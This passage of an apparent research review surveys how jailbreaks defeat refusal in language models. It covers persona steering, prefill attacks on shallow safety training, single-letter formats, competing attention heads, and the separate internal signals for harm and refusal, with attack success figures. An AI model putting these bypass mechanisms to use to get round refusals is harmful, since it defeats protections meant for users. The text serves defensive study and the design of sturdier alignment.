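so γ is $A/(1-\alpha)$. The persona's answer becomes the likelier one when the log-odds reach zero. Setting the formula to zero gives $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}=-(am+b)$, and so the crossing point is

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

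This makes sense only if $am+b$ is negative, since otherwise the persona's answer is at least as likely as the alternative from the start.

As an illustration, take no steering, $b=-8$, $\gamma=1$ and an exponent of 0.5. The log-odds are then $\sqrt N-8$.

| Examples | Log-odds of the persona's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 16 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 36 | −2 | 12% |
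| 64 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | +2 | 88% |
| 144 | +4 | 98% |

The log-odds rise by two from each row to the next, but the probability barely changes over the first 16 examples and then climbs from 12% to 88% between 36 and 100. A modest amount of steering, enough to add two to the log-odds, would raise the probability with 36 examples from 12% to 50%, a level that otherwise takes 64 examples.

The formula has four adjustable numbers. Bigelow and colleagues fitted them using some steering strengths, then predicted the model's behaviour at others. The predictions had a correlation with the measured values of 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossing points. The probability predictions were about as accurate for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples. *Belief or Circuitry* (2026) applies the same kind of equation to a task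 unrelated to safety, in which a model learns a graph from its context.

### How much the good fit proves

A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for a gradual change than it seems. In the worked example, a pure switch would give 0% below 64 examples, 50% at 64 and 100% above. Across the 25 example counts that Bigelow and colleagues tested, this switch has a correlation of about 0.95 with the smooth curve, because the two agree wherever the probability is close to 0% or 100%. The correlation for crossing points shows that the formula predicts where the change happens, but not that it predicts how steep the change is.

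The way steering and examples combine is more informative. More of one can make up for less of the other, at a rate the formula predicts. We would expect this if both add to a running total, but a switch triggered by that total would produce the same trade-off.

The most serious limit is that the researchers fitted their formula to the model's probabilities averaged over 100 different prompts, for each number of examples and steering strength. They say the formula fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. An average can be smooth even if every prompt has a sharp threshold. Suppose each prompt flips the model's probability from 0% to 100% at its own number of examples, and 12% of prompts flip by 36 examples, half by 64 and 88% by 100. The averages would match the table above exactly, even though no single prompt produced a gradual change.

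A persona's answer to a yes/no question is also very different from harmful assistance, because a single word gives nobody dangerous help and leaves no room for a partial answer or a warning. The theory considers only two concepts, the persona and its opposite, although the researchers got good predictions on one task with three possible labels. The limits on steering mentioned earlier also apply. For example, it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini-instruct, and very strong steering moved other models' answers towards 50–50.

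Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, come closer to harmful assistance. They apply the additive log-odds to models that read images as well as text, with a safe mode and a harmful mode in place of personas. If $w$ is the weight of the harmful mode, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$p_s+(p_h-p_s)\,w$$

where $p_s$ and $p_h$ are the chances of a harmful answer in the safe and harmful modes. Zhang and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often with more harmful examples, as they had predicted. However, a rule with a threshold that varies between requests would predict the same.

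They also looked for the modes in the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters. Two clusters scored best, at 96,813 (lower is better), against 100,988 for one and 100,323 for three. A network with an on–off switch would also produce two clusters, and any network might do so if the experimenters give it two distinct kinds of context.

### Moving the input by small amounts

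Text can only change by whole tokens, but the vectors with which a network represents those tokens can change by any amount. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, used this to examine what happens between a harmful request and its jailbroken version. They lined up the vectors of the two prompts, filled any gaps with zeros, and moved along a straight line from one to the other:

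$$X(\eta)=(1-\eta)\,X_{\text{plain}}+\eta\,X_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

with η running from 0 to 1. No text corresponds to the points in between, but the network can still process them.

The researchers describe such changes in terms of "refusal-escape directions". These are small changes to the input that push the model from refusing towards answering while preserving its interpretation of the request as harmful. Mathematically, such a direction is

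$$R=P_{U^\perp}\left(J^{\top}y\right)$$

Here $y$ is the direction in the final activations from refusal to answering, and $J$ describes how those activations respond to small changes in the input. The product $J^{\top}y$ is the input change that most strongly favours answering. $U$ contains the input changes that would alter the perceived harm, and $P_{U^\perp}$ removes them. If refusal depended only on perceived harm, nothing would be left and $R$ would be zero.

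Chen and colleagues collected 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination of five models, with 4 billion to 14 billion weights, and five kinds of attack. A classifier judged the model's output at points along each path. Many outputs became harmful within the first 5% of the path, so a small change in the input often ended the refusal.

The change may be less abrupt than it sounds, because 5% of the path does not correspond to 5% of the change in log-odds. A classifier that labels each output as harmful or not would show a flip even if the log-odds were rising smoothly. The networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the vector at each position towards a standard size. Adding 5% of a token's vector where the plain request had only a zero vector can therefore produce much more than 5% of the token's effect.

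The researchers also assumed, without testing it independently, that the harmful meaning survived. For each pair of prompts, they took $U$ to be the single input direction to which refusal of the plain request was most sensitive, reasoning that this refusal should depend mainly on harm. They found that the refusal-escape direction accounted for most of the shift towards answering, which is unsurprising because removing one direction from an input with many thousands of dimensions usually leaves most of the input's influence in place. They examined only successful jailbreaks and say that comparisons with failed attempts are still needed.

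Experiments that steer the activations directly show more clearly how refusal responds to small changes. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models by adding a refusal-related direction at full and half strength. Full strength raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, and half strength always raised it by less. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points. However, two strengths are too few to show the shape of the curve. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that refusal rises steeply with some directions and more gradually with others.

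Refusal can also change abruptly within a response. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, a probe's refusal score stays high during the reasoning, then drops sharply at the last few tokens. This shows where in the text the change happens, but not how refusal changes as jailbreak prompts get stronger.

### Refusals close to the boundary

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (January 2026), Heverin tested how GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 respond when someone rewords a request they have refused. Despite the paper's title, the requests came directly from the user. Heverin made 25 variations of each of 65 requests refused by GPT-4o and 66 refused by GPT-4.1, then labelled the 3,274 answers by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Even so, at least one variation obtained partial or full help for 27.7% of the original requests to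 GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1.

If every variation had the same 4.4% chance of getting help from GPT-4o, about 67% of the requests would have succeeded at least once. The actual figure is less than half that, so the help was concentrated in a minority of requests. Among those, only about one variation in six got any help. For both models, more than half of the requests never got any. Variations that asked for text such as ransom notes got help 16% of the time from GPT-4o and 24% from GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never did.

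We would expect this pattern if the probability of refusal is far from 50% for most requests and close to it for a few. A refusal rule with gaps could also produce it. Heverin ran each variation only once, so some failures may be due to random sampling rather than wording. Some variations asked for a less detailed or safer answer than the original did, so helping with those was not necessarily a mistake.

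Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, show that an apparently irrelevant change can greatly affect how often a jailbreak succeeds. They kept the jailbreak prompts fixed and changed only the model's preset instructions, adding ordinary personality descriptions. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while a different attack's rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. Without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any of the descriptions.

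A fixed shift in log-odds can explain both the large effects and the complete lack of effect on plain requests. Park and colleagues used greedy decoding, so we can treat each answer as a choice between refusal and compliance. Raising the log-odds of compliance by three moves one request from −8 to −5, which the model still refuses, and another from −2 to +1, which the model now complies with.

However, the personality description behind the 56-point rise added only 4 and 0 points when combined with the other two attacks on the same model. A fixed shift could produce all three results only if the other attacks left most requests far from an even chance of success. Success rates can't confirm this, because they show only which side of the boundary each request is on.

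### What a true jump would look like

To find a discontinuity, researchers would have to plot the log-odds for a single request while increasing the pressure in very small steps. If the process is gradual, halving the step size roughly halves the change per step, but if there is a switch, almost all of the change still happens within one step, however small. The invented figures below compare the earlier worked example with a switch between 60 and 68 examples.

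| Examples | Gradual: log-odds | Gradual: probability | Switch: log-odds | Switch: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −4 | 1.8% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 36 | −2 | 12% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 60 | −0.25 | 44% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 68 | +0.25 | 56% | +4 | 98% |
| 100 | +2 | 88% | +4 | 98% |
| 144 | +4 | 98% | +4 | 98% |

Measuring only at 16 and 144 examples would give identical results for a gradual process and a sudden switch. Between 60 and 68 examples, however, the log-odds rise by half a unit in the gradual process and by eight units in the switch.

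Most networks compute continuous functions of their input vectors, so even a switch would be a very steep slope rather than a break. In practice, a switch would look like a long flat stretch, a jump of many units over a range where neighbouring steps do almost nothing, and another flat stretch. The flat stretches alone would prove little. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, if the safe mode gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the harmful mode 90%, the log-odds of a harmful answer level off at −4.6 and +2.2 even when the evidence for the harmful mode grows steadily. These limits flatten the ends of the curve, but they can't make the log-odds in the middle rise faster than the evidence does.

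None of the experiments above traced such a curve for individual requests for harmful help. The probability that an answer opens with a refusal would be an easy substitute to measure, but it would be a good one only if the opening largely determines the rest of the answer.

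## Why the first words of an answer matter so much

A model could refuse harmful requests by checking its answer as it writes and stopping whenever the content becomes harmful. Or it could have a high probability of opening with words of refusal, and then continue what it began, as language models usually do. Ordinary conversations rarely show which is happening, because an answer that opens with a refusal nearly always stays one. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They found that 99.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals began with the token "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers.

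In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the answer, so the model can no longer open with a refusal, but the content that follows is just as harmful. A model that checks for harm throughout its answer should still stop, while one whose refusals depend on the opening words should continue.

Neither result would settle the dispute between the probability view and the rule view, since a rule could be what makes the model open with a refusal. The result still matters for attacks, because if refusal acts only at the opening, an attacker has to get past it only once.

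### Comparing two models token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called safety training "shallow" if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. To measure its depth, they compared safety-trained models with their base models, which had been through pretraining only. They gave both models the same harmful request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the same harmful answer $y$, then measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were:

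$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Repeating this for each $k$ shows how the divergence changes along the answer. In an invented example, the base model starts to refuse 30% of the time and the trained model 99% of the time, a divergence of about 1.14. A few words into the harmful answer, the base model turns back towards refusal at the next word 1% of the time and the trained model 2% of the time, a divergence of only 0.004.

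The real profiles for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B had roughly this shape, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later on. Several words into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted nearly the same text as a model with no safety training.

The opening words alone can also make base models much less likely to give harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues started these models' answers with a short refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. The models had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making them begin one.

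The arithmetic of response probabilities shows why this leaves a gap. Split a harmful answer $h$ into its opening $h_1$ and everything after it:

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\;P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make an answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its opening. If the opening has a probability of 0.0001 and the rest then follows with probability 0.9, a plain request gets this answer about once in 11,000 tries. If an attacker supplies the opening, the rest still follows with probability 0.9. This prefill starts the model from an opening it would almost never produce by itself, but leaves its conditional probabilities unchanged.

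Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers when Qi and colleagues asked for them directly. When they began its answer with five tokens of a harmful response, the attack success rate was 42.1%. With 40 tokens it was 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five. The base model, which had no safety training, had reached only 68.6%, so the fact that the chat model stayed well below 100% is weak evidence that a refusal check was still working.

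### Why safety training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the importance of the first words to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

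*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation, which would apply even if the data covered the whole refusal evenly. When a model trains on an example response, the push on each correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its response to a harmful request, the push is 0.95. If it gives "help" a probability of 0.98 after "I can't", the push is only 0.02. The model therefore learns to begin refusals but learns little from the rest of their text, which it could already predict.

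Their theorem extends this to repeated training steps and to training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token once a response is under way. The two Llama base models that Lyu and colleagues measured didn't become that certain. Their probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around a half. By the same formula, the push on later tokens would be about half its maximum, a much milder imbalance than the theorem describes.

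*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason for the imbalance: early tokens feed into every later prediction, so they receive training signals from all of those predictions.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

If the missing data is to blame, adding it should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases the example response was an ordinary refusal. In the other half it contained between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal, something nobody would naturally write. The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, and attacks succeeded less often:

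| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model hardly became less useful, with its score in a comparison against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

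Lyu and colleagues tested whether extra safety training of any kind could explain some of these gains against prefills. They trained one copy of the same model on ordinary refusals only and another on refusals that follow 50 tokens of a harmful answer. A 25-token prefill succeeded 75.3% of the time against the first copy and 3.8% against the second, so the difference came from the depth of the training. A 100-token prefill, however, succeeded 20.9% of the time against the second copy. Lyu and colleagues also found that harmful text inserted partway through a refusal can turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after a long refusing opening.

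Much longer prefills show the same decline. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, started answers with up to thousands of tokens of harmful text and looked for a refusal in the next 50. After 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four collections of requests. A version with the deeper training refused between 47% and 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which withstood short prefills better than most models, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. (Inserting the marker that opens the model's turn partway through an answer brought many refusals back, so some sign of harm must have remained available.)

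Later training methods have changed where the divergence falls. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between positions 20 and 100, and that the resulting models resisted prefills better. Models trained to reason about safety with *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) diverge from their base model throughout their responses to harmful requests, but very little on general tasks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the divergence near the start. It trains the model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision token, and the divergence peaks around that token and fades afterwards.

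Shallowness is therefore a common result of safety training. Developers can reduce it but have not eliminated it from the largest models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026) reports that a prefill raised this current Chinese model's rate of harmful compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

### What happens inside a prefilled answer

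Divergence profiles show where training changed a model's predictions, but not why a prefill overrides that training. Kwon investigated this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), using four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused all 100 plain harmful requests, but only 3 when a short agreeable opening to its answer was already written.

A probe for harmfulness, applied to the last token of the prompt, gave an average score between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the model, to requests that switched from refusal to compliance. On Qwen, the average was 0.975, compared with 0.966 for plain requests that the model refused and 0.055 for harmless ones. The prefill could not have lowered these scores, because it comes after the prompt and these networks don't use later text to compute activations at earlier positions. The scores do show that a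 model can represent a request as strongly harmful and still comply.

That representation still had some influence. When Kwon used a weaker opening, Qwen refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. A request's harmfulness score helped predict whether Qwen would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 (0.5 would be chance). The sample is small, but the result is consistent with perceived harm pushing the model towards refusal while the opening pushed it towards compliance.

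Kwon then tried to restore refusals with the prefill still in place, by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations at different positions in the answer. Kwon split a short window into two halves, the first consisting of the prefill and roughly the first seven tokens that the model writes. Adding the direction over the first half restored refusal on 42% of requests, as much as adding it over the whole answer (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal on 6%, even at double strength. The prefill's own positions mattered most. When Kwon added the direction only at the generated tokens, at most 3% of refusals returned.

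The harmfulness direction only partly restores refusal, and some of its effect comes from disturbing the network. In a related test it restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14% on average. A vector pointing from complying to refusing worked better. Kwon computed it by averaging the activations early in the model's refusals of plain requests and subtracting the average for prefilled answers. Adding this vector early in the answer restored refusal on 74% of new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Kwon's vector raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, so it did not make the model refuse everything.

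These results locate the prefill's effect but leave two explanations. The opening might disable a safety component, or it might simply make a matching continuation likely, as any opening does. To separate them, Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from drawing on the prefill through the network's attention heads. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The table gives the share of answers with harmful content:

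| Model | No change | Attention to prefill removed | Equal attention removed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety-trained | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models' harmful answers depended on the opening in much the same way, even though these models had no safety training for a prefill to disable. Kwon therefore attributes the prefill's effect mainly to ordinary autoregressive conditioning, in which the model predicts each word from the words before it. Safety training affects where probability goes when the prefill's effect weakens. The safety-trained model moved about eight times as large a share of the freed probability to refusing words as the base model did.

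This is good evidence that a prefill doesn't need to switch anything off. It is weaker evidence that nothing in the safety-trained model is suppressed, because removing the attention raised refusals only from 3% to 24%, so most of the compliance must have had other causes. The restored refusals also failed to replicate cleanly in the safety-trained 7B model, where the same prefill was weaker to begin with and the model still refused 24% of requests.

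### Heads for continuing and heads for refusing

A few months earlier, in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (March 2026), Deng, Yang and colleagues had attributed the same tension in larger models to competing attention heads. They studied Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5-7B under an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. After finding heads whose activations differed in ways that affected the output, they switched these heads off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

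Multiplying the output of a few heads by five changed Llama's attack success rate in both directions:

| Requests | Unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Amplifying two safety heads had more effect than amplifying one, and larger multipliers generally had more effect than smaller ones. The heads therefore seem to act more like influences that add together than like a switch, although the effects of several heads did not always add up neatly.

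The safety heads had different functions in Llama and Qwen. Deng and colleagues asked each model to judge whether requests were harmful, using a format in which accepting meant "harmful" and declining meant "harmless". Switching off Llama's safety heads reduced correct detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests that they help recognise harm. The same step in Qwen left detection at 97.1%. Amplifying Qwen's heads fivefold reduced it to 44.6%, apparently because the model started declining everything. Qwen's heads therefore seem to carry out refusals instead of recognising harm.

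Like Kwon, Deng and colleagues hold that the tendency to continue existed before safety training, and find that it competes with a learned tendency to refuse. They differ over how concentrated these tendencies are in the model. Kwon switched off the attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time, and this never reduced refusal of plain harmful requests. The results may differ because the experiments started from different odds of refusal. Switching off a head that shifts the log-odds of refusal by two units makes no visible difference when they are at +8, but it changes many answers when an attack has brought them near zero. The name "continuation head" also goes beyond the evidence, since Deng and colleagues identified these heads by their effect on an attack and not by how they continue ordinary text.

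### When an attacker controls only the prompt

Most chatbot users can't write the start of the model's answer, so an attack through the prompt has to make the model produce an agreeable opening itself. To do that, the prompt has to change what the network computes before the first word. The prefill experiments held that computation constant.

Openings still matter for some of these attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that searches for optimised strings usually aim only to make an agreeable opening likely, after which the model continues by itself. Their deeper training helped much less against these strings than against prefills, leaving success rates of 18% to 19% compared with 3% to 5%. If the strings affected only the opening, the training should have protected against both nearly equally well. Perhaps the strings also influence later words, since they remain in the context throughout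 the answer, whereas the training examples paired harmful openings with ordinary requests.

Howard and colleagues showed in sampling experiments with Qwen2.5-7B that the prompt can also keep the model refusing after an unusual opening. An unusual opening commits the model less strongly than an agreeable one, but the result rules out the simplest version of the shallow account, in which only a few stock words prevent a harmful answer.

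Epifantsev and colleagues studied a prompt that requires a single-letter answer, which leaves no room to open with a refusal. They asked 3,668 questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, both as multiple choice and without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions, even when Llama had refused the open version in most of ten attempts. The required format caused this difference, rather than the answer options. For the questions that Llama usually refused, the probability of its refusal token was about 0.5 when the options appeared without a format instruction and about 0.05 when the prompt required a single letter, a fall of roughly three units in log-odds.

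To see how this happens, the researchers estimated what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. With open questions, the refusing token gradually became more likely from layer 11 to layer 25. With multiple-choice questions, the correct letter jumped ahead between layers 15 and 18, and the refusing token never rose. Activations for the multiple-choice version were also only about a third as closely aligned with the refusal direction as those for open questions, near the level for harmless questions.

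Some of this suppression could be crowding, since probabilities add up to one and a likely letter leaves less for everything else. Switching off ten heads that promote the answer letters lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.77 to about 0.64 and raised the refusing token's from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The refusing token would have reached only about 0.012 if all the other tokens had shared the freed probability in proportion, which suggests that crowding isn't the full explanation. Switching off random heads did almost nothing. This causal result holds only for Llama, because Qwen's letter choice held up under the same treatment and its refusals did not return. A single letter is also very limited harmful help, so the experiment shows more about how a format can pre-empt refusal than about how a prompt obtains a long dangerous answer.

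*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the average score of a list of complying words and that of a list of refusing words at every step of an answer. It covered four models and three kinds of attack (optimised strings, fictional framing and multi-turn conversations), with 60 harmful requests for each combination. Successful and failed attacks had begun to separate within five tokens. The average margin over those tokens distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.77, which is informative but far from decisive. In 40.0% of failed attacks and 7.7% of successful ones, the scores favoured compliance before the answer began but refusal on average during it.

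Attacks with similar success rates also differed in when they took effect. To compare them, Park and colleagues placed the average score margin $M$ of the successful attacks on a scale between two reference groups:

$$\frac{M_{\text{successful}}-M_{\text{all harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}}-M_{\text{all harmful}}}$$

A value of 0 matches the average for all harmful requests under the same attack, and 1 matches harmless requests in the same wrapping. Fictional framing succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama, and the successes had a value of 0.35 just before the answer and 0.84 during it. An optimised string succeeded 56.7% of the time on Mistral, where the corresponding values were 0.30 and −0.17. The successes therefore stood out from the average harmful request mainly during the answer on Llama and mainly before it on Mistral. The exact values are uncertain because each group had only about 33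 successes, but the overall difference between the groups was well outside the estimated error.

Stopping answers according to these early scores reduced the average attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. All of the reduction came from blocking attacks that used fictional framing or optimised strings. Multi-turn attacks succeeded just as often as before on all four models.

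## Does the model still recognise the harm?

A jailbreak could affect a model in two ways before the model starts its answer. It could stop the model from recognising the harm, so that the model represents a request for a weapon much as it represents a request for a recipe. Or the model could still recognise the harm, but the jailbreak could prevent that recognition from leading to a refusal. Here, a model "recognises" harm if its activations for a request resemble those for other harmful requests more than those for harmless ones. This does not imply that the model is aware of the harm.

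If a jailbreak prompt hid the harm from the model, both views could explain why the model complied. On the rule view, the harm detector was not triggered, while on the probability view, the model gave the request the kind of answer that harmless-looking requests usually get.

Compliance despite recognised harm tells us more, because it means that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, as the rule view holds. It doesn't rule out the probability view, though, because a refusal signal may still be present but outweighed. Researchers therefore have to measure harm and refusal separately:

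| Harm signal | Refusal signal | Likely reason the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The jailbreak hid the harm |
| High | Low | The jailbreak broke the link from harm to refusal |
| High | High | Something else outweighed the refusal |

### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction isn't enough to make this distinction, since it may represent harm as well as refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to separate the two. Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that a model may stop refusing a request when these tokens are missing, so they read the activations at both the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template.

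The researchers located two reference clusters of activations at the end of the instruction and again at the end of the template, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then compared the model's mistakes with these clusters. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model had accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it had refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the template this reversed, and the mistakes lay closer to the instructions that the model had treated the same way. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the first position and refusal a few tokens later.

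The difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, this direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their conference slides give these examples:

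| Request | Without steering | Changing the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing. Adding the direction makes a model refuse a plain harmless request, but here it makes the model answer with a word of agreement, so the direction can't simply be making refusal words more likely.

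The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct verdict on the cake and a typical word of refusal. Steering may have left the model's judgement unchanged, or it may have changed it slightly while pushing so hard towards "No" that the change didn't show. The bomb example supports at least the push towards "No", since "No" is the wrong verdict there. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the refusal direction directly triggers words that mean refusal.

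They then applied the same measurements to jailbreaks that used optimised strings, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some prompts. Those prompts fit the second row of the first table, where the jailbreak breaks the link between harm and refusal.

Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall in. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. Qwen2's activations thus held information about harm that did not lead it to refuse. But Latent Guard classified the other quarter of these successful attacks as harmless, so persuasion must sometimes also keep the model from recognising the harm, or at least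 keep this detector from finding it.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals without erasing its internal harmfulness signal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the signal hardly changed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for training on harmless data. At the request, a probe fitted before fine-tuning still separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as it had before. At the end of the template, in models whose refusals had weakened, it kept only 0.38 of its original separation. A new probe fitted after fine-tuning kept 0.67, so some of the apparent loss came from the information moving to a different direction.

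That study also checked whether its probes were detecting something simpler than harm. The probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on 202 pairs with identical word counts, and the researchers tested them on requests from new sources, including harmless ones written to look harmful. These results make it more plausible that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising the harm, although they come from retraining rather than a jailbreak.

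### Evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026, first posted in 2024) found that effective jailbreaks usually do reduce the harm signal. The study examined 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. Most of its analysis covers four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, with further tests on three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak.

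They built their harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words and the sentence structure. This controls for topic and style better than taking the two groups from unrelated collections. They then measured how closely the activations at the end of the instruction lined up with this direction. For plain harmful questions, the alignment rose quickly at that point. For successful jailbreaks, it was lower in most models, with the largest drop in Vicuna 13B and a much smaller one in MPT 7B.

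Attacks that lowered the harm signal more weren't reliably more effective. Poem-based attacks lowered it more than most, yet they succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play attack lowered it less but succeeded about 96% of the time. If attacks worked only by hiding the harm, we would expect their success rates to follow the size of the drop more closely.

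Ball and colleagues were also concerned that activations at the end of the instruction might reflect the decision to refuse. They repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens and reached similar conclusions, but the drop in measured harmfulness was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. Some of the drop in the first analysis may therefore have reflected a weaker refusal signal.

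Their steering experiment gives stronger evidence. For each kind of jailbreak, they took the activations for requests with the jailbreak, subtracted those for the same requests without it, and averaged the differences. This average, the "jailbreak vector", captures the typical shift that the attack causes. They then subtracted one attack's vector while the model answered prompts that used other attacks, and these prompts mostly failed, although all of them had previously succeeded.

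To find out how much of this effect came from harmfulness, they removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors and tried again. The table gives the share of previously successful attacks that still worked:

| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
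| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |

In four of these models, removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors undid much of their protection. In MPT 7B it made almost no difference, which fits the small drop in that model's harm signal. Even with that direction removed, the vectors worked better than random ones in all five models, so attacks must have something else in common.

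Subtracting a jailbreak vector comes closer to a fair test than amplifying refusal does, because it roughly reverses what the jailbreak did. The reversal is inexact because the researchers rescaled the vectors to a common size and applied them at every token, including those of the answer. The steering also lowered Qwen's score on a broad knowledge test by 16 percentage points, and the random vectors alone stopped between a fifth and two-fifths of the attacks.

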